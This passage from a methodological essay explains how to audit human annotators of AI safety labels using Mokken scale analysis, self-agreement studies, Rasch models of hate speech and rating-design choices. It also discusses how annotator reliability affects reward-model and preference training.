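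Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found something similar for hate speech. Twenty-two annotators who had passed all attention checks relabelled 96 texts after two to eight weeks. They repeated their own label 74.5% of the time, while two different people agreed 64.2% of the time. Half of the repeated texts were switched between English and German the second time, but this did not lower consistency.

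These figures suggest inconsistency explains much of the disagreement. If all annotators shared the same view of each text and varied only at random, two people would agree about as often as one person agrees with themselves. The annotators changed their own label on about 25% of hate speech texts and differed from each other on about 36%. Random inconsistency could therefore account for roughly 70% of the disagreement in the hate speech experiment and about 80% in the offensive language experiment. Both experiments were small, and the second used texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

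Averages also hide large differences between annotators. In the hate speech study, self-agreement ranged from 20% to 91.6%. Someone labeling by coin toss would repeat about half of their labels, so 20% suggests a systematic reversal more than guessing. The researchers changed the order of the answer options for some texts, and the annotator with 20% self-agreement may not have noticed.

Repeat ratings of general preferences are not much more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, and chose the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons.

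The nearest evidence for graded harm comes from similar prompts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven pairs of them from *PluriHarms*, where annotators score harm from 0 to 100. Three pairs had the same meaning in different words, and in 16.7% of these comparisons an annotator's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, but annotators scored it at least 15 points lower than the other in about 8% of comparisons. Some of those annotators may have disagreed with the researchers about which prompt was more harmful.

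The more inconsistent half of the annotators also gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm ratings towards leniency. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, because an annotator who scores nearly every harmful prompt at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Raw self-agreement also falls when an annotator becomes stricter or more lenient between sessions, even if they still order the cases the same way. An auditor can avoid this by treating the two sessions as two annotators and calculating H between them. In the six-case example, a minority annotator who kept the same ordering would score 1, and one who guessed would average 0.

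### New cases and stated reasons

An auditor should also check the groups on cases that weren't used to find them. In a large pool, some annotators will resemble each other by luck. If 104 annotators guessed on 50 cases, using each score equally often, the most similar of the 5,356 pairs would typically have an H of about 0.5. The auditor can form groups from half of the cases and calculate H within and between them on the other half. If a group arose by chance, H within the group will fall to about the level of H with outsiders.

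Predicting an individual's ratings is a related test, because nobody can predict pure noise. Li and colleagues found that models tailored to individual annotators predicted harm ratings in *PluriHarms* more accurately than models of the consensus. This shows that the differences between annotators are partly systematic, but not that annotators order prompts differently, because learning how strict each annotator is would also improve the predictions.

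Demographic groups are a poor substitute for groups found in the ratings, as the small demographic differences in agreement on the image ratings suggested. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation in annotators' text labels may come from how individuals respond to particular texts, and less from the annotators' characteristics or the texts alone.

Neither repeat ratings nor new cases can show what a stable annotator is measuring. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who consistently gives the criterion a different meaning will pass a consistency check. For example, an annotator might read "harmful" as "illegal". Written reasons can reveal this, as interviews did for the psychiatrist who gave high marks only when a chatbot reminded users that it was an AI.

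Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. Two months later, the annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. The model's estimates imply that a typical annotator has about an 18% chance of departing from the consensus on a typical sentence pair, but only about a 7% chance of later rejecting their own answer. The 7% figure is uncertain, with an interval from about 2% to 21%. These estimates suggest that annotators stand by many of their minority answers, at least in this task, which is unrelated to safety.

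The same design can reveal groups of annotators. Annotators who regularly accept each other's reasons and reject other people's probably share an interpretation. For harm labels, this would help distinguish a minority that has noticed coded slurs from one that has misread the scale, because the two groups' reasons should differ even if their scores are identical.

Asking annotators for their own reasons is safer than having an outsider infer them from the text. In *Consistency is Key*, two researchers classified texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. For offensive language, their kappa was only 0.26 before they discussed their differences. Across the experiment's four tasks, their final classifications were not significantly related to how often annotators agreed with themselves or with each other.

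## Which harm categories can be ordered by severity

Annotators who agree about which of two threats is worse may still disagree about whether a threat is worse than a slur. An audit of harm categories therefore needs to test separately whether annotators order cases within a category the same way and whether ratings from different categories form a single scale of overall harm.

### Two questions, two layouts

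Answering the first question requires a separate table for each category, with annotators in the columns. The table for violence contains either only the violent cases or only the answers to the question about violence, and its H measures how consistently annotators order the cases.

The second question needs the layout with harm categories in the columns, which is possible only if annotators scored every case separately for each harm, as the DICES raters did. H then shows whether cases that score high for a rare harm also tend to score high for the more common ones.

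Many projects collect only one overall harm score per case, so there are no category columns. The analyst can instead keep the annotators in the columns and compare H across all cases with H within each category. In the earlier example of five annotators and six cases, suppose the first three cases are biased and the last three are violent. H is then 1 within each category but only 0.07 across all six cases, because the annotators disagree about which category is worse.

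Conversely, H can be high for a whole set of cases but 0 within each category. Suppose that half the cases involve bias and half involve violence. Each annotator tosses a coin for each case, scoring bias 0 or 1 and violence 2 or 3. H is 0.80 for the whole set because the annotators all rate violence as worse than bias, but it is 0 within each category because their ratings there are random.

### The range problem

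H may be low in a category because its cases vary less in severity, so a low H does not by itself show that annotators are less reliable there.

Suppose that two equally strict annotators give scores equal to a case's severity plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Their scores covary only because of severity, so the covariance equals the variance of severity. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the largest possible covariance is the variance of one annotator's scores. So:

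H = Var(severity) / (Var(severity) + 1)

H is 0.5 in a category where severity has a variance of 1, and 0.2 in one where the variance is 0.25. The annotators are equally careful in both categories, but by Mokken's cut-offs the first is a strong scale and the second is not a scale.

A human check of an image dataset shows how much the spacing of cases matters. The builders of *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) gave each image and its accompanying exchange one of five safety levels, then asked people which of two examples was riskier, or whether they were equal:

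| Pairs of examples | Chose the one with the higher label | Called them equal | Chose the one with the lower label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level apart | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

A category whose cases all fell into two neighbouring levels would look much less orderly than one that covered all five.

Deliberate selection can narrow the range in the same way. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes prompts that annotators rated on a four-point harm scale. Kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced the scale to safe and harmful. They had expected moderate agreement because they chose borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. When annotators disagreed, they were usually only one level apart.

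One remedy is to take the same number of cases at each severity level from every category and have the same annotators score them all. People outside the annotator pool should assign the levels, because the spread of the pool's own scores is a poor guide to the spread of true severity. For example, a category with a severity variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 1.75 has the same total variance as one where both are 1, but its H is 0.125 instead of 0.5.

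Matching assumes that levels 2 and 3 are as far apart for bias as they are for violence, which is part of what the analyst wants to find out about a shared scale. Estimating the noise directly, as half the average squared difference between the two annotators' scores, avoids that assumption. In the example, this estimate is 1 in both categories, which correctly shows that the annotators are equally careful in both. If the annotators differ in strictness, the analyst has to subtract each one's average score first. This method works badly when many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale, where there is less room for noise.

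Sampling error can also produce differences between categories. *The Factor Structure of the Forms of Self-Criticising/Attacking & Self-Reassuring Scale*, a study that computed H separately in thirteen populations, warns that its standard errors can be large even in large samples. When two categories contain different cases, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If H is 0.50 for violence and 0.38 for bias, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06, the difference is 0.12 and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.27. Because the interval includes zero, the data would not show that annotators order violent cases more consistently than cases of bias. If both scores come from the same conversations, the estimates are not independent, and the analyst can instead get an interval by resampling whole conversations.

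### Agreement by category in DisaBench

Agreement between annotators on disability harms also varies by category. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four annotators with experience of disability rated 175 prompts in twelve harm categories. Two of the four then labelled each of 525 chatbot replies as harmful or safe. Kappa for the replies was only 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant). It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

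The kappa for the pity category rests on 33 replies, three to each of 11 prompts, and could easily be wrong by 0.3 in either direction. Harmful replies were unusually common for stereotyping, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. Still, the pattern in these figures is plausible. People can usually see that telling a blind user to touch a hot pan is dangerous, but whether a sympathetic reply is pitying depends on norms that disabled people themselves dispute.

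The high agreement on stereotyping also makes the low scores for bias in the image ratings harder to interpret. "Bias" can cover both crude stereotypes and subtle slights, and annotators may order the stereotypes much more consistently than the slights.

When annotators rated prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5, their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, so they differed widely in strictness. Yet Kim and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 between the annotators' orderings of the categories. Each category's average covers at least ten prompts, which removes most of the noise, so this correlation is weak evidence that annotators agree on the order of prompts within a category. Such an order would be hard to detect for erasure because its ten prompts averaged 4.55 out of 5, which leaves little room for differences.

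### Within-annotator and between-annotator H

When each case has several annotators and each annotator answers several questions, the analyst can give each case-annotator pair its own row. This keeps all the scores, but an ordinary H then mixes case effects with annotator effects.

Two-level Mokken analysis separates them. The statistician Tom Snijders proposed it in 2001 for yes-or-no answers, and Crisan and colleagues extended the coefficients to graded ones. The model describes how severe case *s* seems to annotator *r* as:

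Θ_sr = Γ_s + Δ_sr

Γ_s is the severity of the case. Δ_sr is the annotator's deviation, which combines general strictness with a personal reaction to that particular case.

*Within-annotator H* compares one annotator's answers to two questions about the same case. *Between-annotator H* compares one annotator's answer to the first question with a different annotator's answer to the second, again for the same case. Both divide a weighted count of Guttman errors by the count expected by chance, which is the same for both:

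H_W = 1 − F_W / E

H_B = 1 − F_B / E

If the model holds, H_B cannot exceed H_W, and the two are equal when annotators have no deviations. Snijders suggested that an H_W above 0.2 and an H_B above 0.1 are reasonable. For the ratio H_B / H_W, he called 0.3 reasonable and 0.6 excellent. These are rules of thumb, like Mokken's cut-offs.

Crisan and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two questions, each scored from 0 to 2. In the terms used here, there are three cases and twelve annotators, each of whom rates one case:

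| Case | Each annotator's answers to questions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) |

Both steps of question 1 are more common than either step of question 2, so four pairs of answers are Guttman errors. Their weights are 2 for (0, 1), 4 for (0, 2), 1 for (1, 1) and 2 for (1, 2).

Only one annotator makes an error within their own answers, by giving case 1 a 0 and a 1. The error has a weight of 2 and case 1 has four annotators, so the average for that case is 2/4 = 0.5. The other two cases each average 0, so the mean across the three cases is 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167.

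For the between-annotator count, the analyst pairs each annotator's answer to question 1 with every other annotator's answer to question 2:

- Case 1 has 12 such pairs. Two are (0, 1) and one is (1, 1), so the total weight is 5 and the average is 0.417.
- Case 2 has six pairs. Two are (1, 1), so the average is 0.333.
- Case 3 has 20 pairs. One is (1, 2), so the average is 0.100.

The mean of the three is 0.283. The count expected by chance is 0.334, so H_W = 1 − 0.167 / 0.334 = 0.50 and H_B = 1 − 0.283 / 0.334 = 0.15. The ratio H_B / H_W is 0.30, which only just counts as reasonable.

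### How a general impression inflates H

A large gap between the two coefficients often means that annotators let a general impression of a case influence every answer, which psychologists call the halo effect. An annotator who finds a reply distasteful may rate it high for violence, bias and misinformation alike, while a colleague who finds it harmless rates it low for all three. Each annotator's answers are consistent with each other, so H_W is high, but they are little help in predicting another annotator's answers.

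Suppose the case's severity contributes a variance of 1 to every answer, the annotator's general impression contributes 4, and noise in each answer contributes 5. If all the answers have the same distribution, H_W is (1 + 4) / 10, or 0.5, and H_B is 1 / 10, or 0.1. An analyst who computed only H_W would report a strong scale of overall harm, although most of the variance the questions share comes from the annotator. Differences in strictness have the same effect, because a strict annotator scores every question higher.

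Crisan and colleagues found a gap of this size in real data. They analyzed answers from 659 Dutch students, taught by 30 teachers, to 11 questions about how well their own teacher had supported them. An ordinary analysis gave an H of 0.58, which indicates a strong scale, and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, which is usually taken as very reliable. H_W was also 0.58, since it is the same calculation, but H_B was only 0.14, so the questions measured students' opinions well but were much less good at measuring the teachers.

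Such ratings can still be useful if there are enough annotators for individual impressions to average out. In the invented example, the average impression of 40 annotators has a variance of 4 / 40, or 0.1, compared with a severity variance of 1. With three annotators per case, it is 4 / 3, or 1.33, so impressions would contribute more than severity to the variation in average ratings.

For yes-or-no answers, Koopman and colleagues prove that a higher total across annotators and questions implies a higher average severity, provided each case has at least as many annotators as questions. A project with ten questions and four annotators per case does not meet that condition, so it has only the weaker guarantee about splitting the cases into two groups at a single total.

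### Annotators who rate many cases

The two-level model assumes that each case gets its own random sample of annotators, just as each teacher had a different class. Safety projects rarely work this way. In DICES-350, the same 104 raters judged every conversation, so a strict rater's deviation recurs in all 350 rows and the deviations are not independent across cases. Koopman and colleagues leave designs in which annotators rate several cases to future work. An analyst can still calculate H_W and H_B from such a table, but the theory behind them and their standard errors do not strictly apply.

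With a complete table, the analyst can use a simpler method. The first step is to compute H across the harm categories for one annotator at a time, which removes differences in strictness between annotators. The second is to compute H between one annotator's violence scores and another's bias scores for the same cases. If the second H is much lower than the first, the annotators' general impressions of each case probably inflated the first.

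For data that do fit the two-level design, Koopman and colleagues derived standard errors in 2022 that account for several rows coming from the same group. The monotonicity check also has a two-level version. For each annotator and question, its rest score averages the other annotators' totals on the other questions. In simulations, a slightly different version of the check produced few false alarms but often missed real violations at the case level.

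### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The largest attempt to combine several harm questions into one scale used a Rasch model instead of Mokken's method. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which consist of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and the answers of 11,143 annotators to ten questions about them.

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) explain how they built a hate speech scale. They began with a theory of eight levels, from supportive speech through neutral remarks, bias, hostility and dehumanization to calls for genocide. They then wrote questions meant to be informative at different points along that range. Hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so they used a preliminary model to oversample comments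 that were likely to be hateful or supportive.

Each annotator rated 20 new comments and six from a reference set chosen to represent the levels. The new comments were assigned so that each would get four ratings. The overlaps linked all the annotators in one network, so the model could estimate everyone's strictness even though most pairs of annotators shared few comments. The design also ensured that every annotator saw comments from across the range.

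All ten questions fitted the model by the researchers' standard, an infit and outfit between 0.7 and 1.3. In the table, a question with a higher difficulty needs a more hateful comment to get a high answer. The last column shows how many answer options Sachdeva and colleagues kept:

| Question | Difficulty (logits) | Infit | Outfit | Options kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 5 of 5 |
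| Disrespect | −2.26 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 5 of 5 |
| Attacking or defending | −1.10 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 4 of 5 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 4 of 5 |
| Inferior status | −0.51 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 2 of 5 |
| Dehumanization | 0.61 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 2 of 5 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 3 of 5 |
| Hate speech, yes or no | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 |
| Call for violence | 2.22 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 2 of 5 |
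| Call for genocide | 3.11 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 2 of 5 |

The order is sensible, with sentiment at the bottom and genocide at the top. Kennedy and colleagues kept all ten questions but merged answer options on eight of them because annotators did not use the options consistently. (They may have merged fewer in the 2020 paper, which reports 33 possible totals, while the options in the table allow only 22.) They also excluded 31.6% of the annotators, for reasons that included finishing too fast, rarely noticing which group a comment was about, and having an infit below 0.37 or above 1.9.

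The good fit is therefore partly a result of these choices. Sachdeva and colleagues say they chose the mergers to improve the model's statistics, and removing annotators who fit badly makes the remaining data fit better. Some of those removed were surely careless, but others may have had a coherent ordering of their own, which would also give them a high infit.

Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.5 for the questions as first worded and rose after the mergers. Kennedy and colleagues regard low agreement as acceptable because, under the model, a strict and a lenient annotator should answer differently. They report a reliability of 0.94 for the comments' scores. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* infers from this figure that five or six levels of hatefulness can be distinguished. In the reference set, the average score rose from level to level, but hostility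 was barely separate from dehumanization, and violence from genocide.

That reliability estimate is probably too high. The model treats one annotator's ten answers about a comment as independent once severity, strictness and difficulty are known, so it doesn't account for a general impression of the comment that influences all ten. Kennedy and colleagues plan to add a "rater bundle" model, which allows an annotator's answers to depend on each other, and expect it to estimate reliability more accurately. They also oversampled extreme comments, which widened the range of severity, so the same questions would separate ordinary comments less well.

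The answers also show signs of more than one dimension. Correlations between questions ranged from 0.31 to 0.93. Violence and genocide correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with most of the other questions. The correlations allow for how rare each answer is, so rarity alone should not produce such a wide range. If all ten questions reflected one quantity equally well, their correlations should be more alike. The corpus is public and includes each annotator's answers, so other researchers could compute H_W and H_B for it.

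### Do different harms share one scale?

The corpus's questions cover many aspects of one harm category, and they can form a scale because they range from milder to more severe harm. A comment that calls for genocide is nearly always disrespectful too, but most disrespectful comments do not call for genocide. Violence, sexual content and bias have no such order. Instructions for making a bomb need not be sexual or biased, and a sexist joke need not be violent.

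Mokken's H can test for a sequence, but the result depends heavily on which cases the developer collects. Suppose 100 cases include 20 that are only violent, 20 that are only biased, 10 that are both and 50 that are neither. Even with perfectly accurate labels, H between the two categories is 0.05. If the developer adds 900 harmless cases, H rises to 0.31, enough for a weak scale, although the harmful cases are the same. The increase mostly reflects the difference between harmful and harmless cases. To find out whether a total across categories can rank harmful cases, an analyst should compute H on those cases alone.

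Some recent benchmarks define severity by consequences, which assumes that different harms share one scale. *MME-Safety* (2026) has a language model score requests from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 means minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 means irreversible but nonlethal harm, and 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic harm. This gives every case a position, but it fixes how different harms compare before anyone rates them. For example, an insult that does lasting damage to someone's dignity is hard to place on a scale whose top levels are reserved for deaths and catastrophes.

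People may agree on a common order when the harms are similar in kind. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other AI systems that act in physical settings, rates different hazards on one scale from 1 to 10 by averaging two language models' scores. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.94. People agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs, but the test was fairly easy because every pair spanned different severity levels and half were at least two levels apart. Physical hazards also share an obvious measure of severity, which is how badly they could injure someone.

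Kim and colleagues chose three separate severity ratings for disability harms over a single score. Their annotators rated each prompt as mild, moderate or severe for how urgently it needs a response, its legal consequences, and the harm to the person. The researchers argue that dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequences, while denying someone the right to vote may pose no immediate physical danger.

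A total can hide how two harms differ. If the three grades are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the dangerous advice might get a 3 for harm to the person and a 1 for legal consequences, while the denial of voting rights gets a 1 and a 3. Both add up to 4, but the advice is worse if personal harm counts double, and the denial is worse if legal consequences do. The ratings don't determine which weights are right.

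Annotators asked for one overall harm score do compare harms across categories, and those in *DisaBench* put the categories in almost the same order. This is the strongest argument for ordering categories by severity, but the agreement shows that a particular group of people shares priorities, not that the harms are amounts of the same thing. Another group could weigh the categories differently while ordering the cases within each category in exactly the same way.

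A developer with a limited review budget still has to decide whether to deal with the dangerous advice or the denial of rights first. An overall score can be a reasonable way to decide if annotators score each dimension of severity separately and the developer keeps those scores and chooses the weights openly. Mishra and colleagues assume that severity has one dimension, but note that their measures could be applied to each dimension in turn if annotators had scored them separately.

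## What data an audit needs and how its results enter training

Mokken's checks compare annotators on cases they have all scored, and most safety projects collect few such cases. A developer who wants an audit therefore has to plan for it before collecting labels.

### How many shared cases

Suppose 100 annotators score 20,000 cases, with three random annotators per case. Each annotator scores 600 cases, but two annotators share on average only:

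20,000 × (3 × 2) / (100 × 99) ≈ 12 cases

This is far too few. The two annotators in the earlier example each flag 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, which gives an H of 0.36 when half the cases are severe. The 95% margin of error for their H is roughly ±0.53 with 12 shared cases, ±0.26 with 50 and ±0.10 with 350.

The developer could instead divide the same 60,000 ratings so that all 100 annotators score a common set of 300 cases and three random annotators score each of 10,000 others. Every pair then shares at least 300 cases, but the developer gets about half as many labelled cases. Small annotator pools need less planning. If ten annotators score 3,000 cases, with three annotators per case, each pair shares about 200 cases.

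The search for groups of annotators needs the most cases. Straat, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2014), in *Minimum sample size requirements for Mokken scale analysis*, tested how many people must answer a questionnaire before the automated procedure puts no more than 5% of the questions in the wrong scale. It took 250 to 500 people when the questions were good and 1,250 to 1,750 when they were poor. With safety labels, cases take the place of people and annotators take the place of questions, so a developer who wants to find groups within each harm category needs that many cases per category.

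The common set also needs enough severe cases. Suppose an annotator flags 60% of moderately harmful cases but only 40% of the worst ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, the analyst needs about 77 cases in each group. If 5% of ordinary traffic is severe, a random sample would need more than 1,500 cases to include 77 severe ones, so oversampling severe cases reduces the number of cases annotators must label. Oversampling can raise H, so the resulting values describe the common set and not ordinary traffic.

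### When ratings are missing

If a complete table is impossible, the analyst can fill in the missing scores. *Exploring Incomplete Rating Designs With Mokken Scale Analysis* tested this on simulated ratings and on real ratings of student writing. The researchers deleted some ratings, filled the gaps by four methods, and compared the results with those from the full data. Simple methods based on rater and student averages recovered the monotonicity results and H fairly accurately. Results for invariant rater ordering, which checks whether annotators keep the same order of strictness, changed somewhat unpredictably.

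Filling in from averages can make an erratic annotator look sensible. In the invented table, D gave case 3 the top score and case 5 the bottom one. Suppose those two scores were missing. A common method estimates each as the case's average plus the annotator's average minus the overall average:

- Case 3: 0.33 + 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.53, which rounds to 1
- Case 5: 2 + 1.5 − 1.3 = 2.2, which rounds to 2

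D's H with A rises from 0.20 to 0.57. The example is extreme because these are D's two oddest scores, but the method always pulls an annotator towards the consensus. In a project with 100 annotators and three ratings per case, the formula would fill in 97% of the table, so the audit would mostly test the formula's values instead of the annotators' own ratings.

Imputation is even riskier when the analyst is looking for groups. *Investigating psychometric properties and dimensional structure of an educational environment measure (DREEM)* cites simulations in which every imputation method changed the clusters that Mokken's procedure found.

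The analyst can calculate H for each pair of annotators from the cases they share, so H does not require imputation. *Imputation by the mean score should be avoided*, a study of patient questionnaires, computed H this way. It found that analysing only the available answers was a good alternative to simple imputation, even when the chance of an answer being missing depended on what the answer would have been. Safety labels could go missing in this way if annotators skip the cases they find most disturbing.

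According to *Applying Mokken Scaling Techniques to Incomplete Rating Designs for Educational Performance Assessments* (2020), Mokken's techniques can work with incomplete ratings if each rater shares test-takers with at least two other raters. This condition doesn't specify how many test-takers they must share. A rater who shared only five with each of two others would meet it, but the estimates would be useless.

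Other methods work better with gaps in the ratings. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* shows how to estimate reliability when the gaps are planned. For the many-facet Rasch model, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings per case, with enough overlap to link all the raters. Wind and Jones (2019) could detect rater effects under three types of rating design in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, but how well they could detect them depended on the design, the type of effect and the share of raters who showed it.

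A Rasch adjustment can also make scores worse. *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs on Results from Many-Facets-Rasch Model Analyses* (McEwen, 2018) compared sparse rating designs with a complete one. Many of the raw averages were closer to the complete results than the adjusted averages were, especially when few ratings linked the raters. A developer whose annotators are linked by few ratings therefore can't assume that adjusted scores are better than raw ones.

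### Pairs, cut-offs and averages

The checks that matter depend on what the developer will train. Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers reply *x* to reply *y* as:

P(x preferred to y) = exp(r_x) / (exp(r_x) + exp(r_y))

Here r_x and r_y are the reward model's scores for the two replies. Only their difference matters, so adding a constant to both changes nothing. In safety training, the preferred reply is the one with the lower harm score.

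Suppose the eight invented cases are replies to one prompt, and the developer forms pairs from each annotator's own scores, leaving out ties:

| Annotator | Pairs with a preference, out of 28 | Preferences that contradict A's |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | – |
| B | 20 | 0 |
| C | 16 | 0 |
| D | 24 | 8 |

The difference in strictness between A and B has disappeared. B supplies four fewer pairs than A because B scored the first four cases 0, but none of B's preferences conflicts with A's. D's contradictions remain. For this use, a developer should look at monotonicity and H, and can ignore a low kappa that comes only from strictness.

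Both scores in a pair must come from the same annotator. If annotator A scored case 5 and annotator B scored case 7, both cases would get a 2 and look equally harmful, even though both annotators consider case 7 worse.

Pairwise comparisons do not solve the problem of a coherent minority. If three annotators consistently prefer one reply and two prefer the other, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(3/2), or about 0.41, which means a 60% preference for the first reply. The model would learn the same difference from five unsure annotators whose choices split three to two.

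A classifier with a fixed cut-off needs annotators to agree on the threshold for harm as well as on the order of cases. If a score of at least 1 counts as harmful, A calls cases 3 to 8 harmful and B calls only cases 5 to 8 harmful. Their H at this cut-off is 1, but their kappa is 0.5. Recoding cannot fix the difference, because B gave cases 3 and 4 the same score as cases 1 and 2. If A mostly reviews violent cases and B mostly reviews biased ones, the classifier will learn to be stricter about violence. The developer should check kappa and each annotator's flag rate at the cut-off used for training, and assign cases to annotators at random.

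Training a model to predict average scores requires annotators to rank cases in the same order and use the scale similarly. If A is the only annotator who scores case 3 and B is the only one who scores case 5, both cases get an average of 1. Even when every annotator scores every case, those who spread their scores widely have more influence. C's scores have a variance of 2.25 and B's have a variance of 0.69, so C affects the averages more, although B distinguishes three levels of harm and C only two.

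### The audit, step by step

1. **Inspect each annotator's scores.** Look for people who gave every case the same score, avoided part of the scale, or changed their habits partway through. H is undefined for someone who never varies, so this step has to come first.
2. **Check monotonicity.** If an annotator has reversed the scale, confirm it with them and recode their scores before going further, because one reversed annotator lowers everyone else's H.
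3. **Compute H for each annotator in each harm category, with standard errors.** Someone may order violent cases well and biased cases badly.
4. **Look for groups.** Find them in half of the cases and confirm them in the other half. This must come before any exclusions, because a low H can mean either noise or a different ordering.
5. **Compare annotators and groups with an outside reference**, such as expert labels. Calculate the share of unsafe reference labels at each score an annotator gives.
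6. **Read the cases behind each warning**, with the annotators' reasons if available.
7. **Decide what to do about each annotator or group**: retrain, reweight, model separately or exclude.

Step 6 can reveal things that the statistics cannot. Movva and colleagues read the DICES-350 conversations on which GPT-4 and the human majority disagreed. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most annotators called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most annotators called safe, and in 15 of them the chatbot had made a biased statement or had failed to challenge one. GPT-4 was more lenient than the crowd about advice and stricter about bias, so a single correction for strictness would not reconcile them. The developer has to decide whether a chatbot should give advice on such personal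 or professional questions at all.

### Retrain, reweight, model separately or exclude

Retraining suits annotators who have misunderstood the task, such as those who reversed the scale or read "harmful" as "illegal". It also suits careful annotators whose thresholds differ from a written policy. Afterwards, the developer should have them score some old cases again and some new ones, to see whether the retraining worked.

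Reweighting suits annotators whose scores are noisy but still informative, such as the 50 weak annotators in the earlier example, whom a minimum H of 0.3 would exclude.

If a group of annotators has its own stable ordering, the developer can train a separate model for each group, or one model with a separate output for each group. This preserves the groups' different views, but someone still has to decide which output to use when the product must block or allow a request.

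Exclusion is the last resort, for annotators whose scores remain unrelated to everyone else's and to their own earlier scores. Fixed quotas are a poor way to choose them because they flag the same share of annotators however good or bad the pool is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, for example, suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on each index, which always flags about 5% of the pool. They intend this rule to identify raters for targeted remediation, where a false alarm does little harm, and it would be much harder to defend as a rule for dismissal.

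Much of the advice Mishra and colleagues give for their two measures also applies to Mokken's checks. When a rater or group does badly on both measures, they recommend examining the scores and the reference labels on a small set of trusted cases, and perhaps revising the instructions for the crowd and the experts. When higher scores are not better evidence of harm, they recommend checking for habits such as using only the ends of the scale, and finding the scores at which the evidence stops improving. When a rater gives the same score to safe and unsafe cases, they recommend comparing those cases in pairs to see whether they are hard to tell apart.

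Before training a reward model on crowd ratings, a developer would inspect the cases that a low-scoring group rated high and low to see whether they reflect a distinct view of safety, then include, exclude or reweight particular cases. Mishra and colleagues state that their measures are not meant for excluding groups whose ratings respond less to a chosen reference.

They also suggest selecting the most responsive raters from every group when safety training follows written guidelines. This keeps every group in the pool, but it could still lose what is distinctive about a group's judgments. If a group disagrees with the guidelines for good reason, the members who match the guidelines best are the least likely to express that disagreement. A developer who follows this advice should therefore also select some members of each group at random.

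### Does filtering or weighting annotators improve a model?

There is little direct evidence on how annotation quality affects the performance of the resulting model, and most of it concerns helpfulness rather than safety. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes the link as unclear. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) adds that because annotators differ in their preferences, there is no correct label to check them against.

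The most relevant experiment is by Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies. Their method has four steps:

1. For each annotator, estimate the chance of each answer (first reply, second reply or tie) given each possible true preference.
2. Use those estimates to infer the true preference for every pair, then update the estimates, and repeat until they settle.
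3. Score each annotator's reliability as the average chance of giving the right answer.
4. Drop pairs whose inferred answer is a tie, and give the rest more weight when reliable annotators agree.

They then trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks. The length-controlled figure corrects for a bias towards longer answers.

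| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators count equally | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Pairs with the lowest stated confidence removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighting by agreement only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred preferences only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The length-controlled figure rose in all 12 comparisons across two datasets, two language models and three training methods. The Arena-Hard figure rose in ten of them and fell slightly in the other two.

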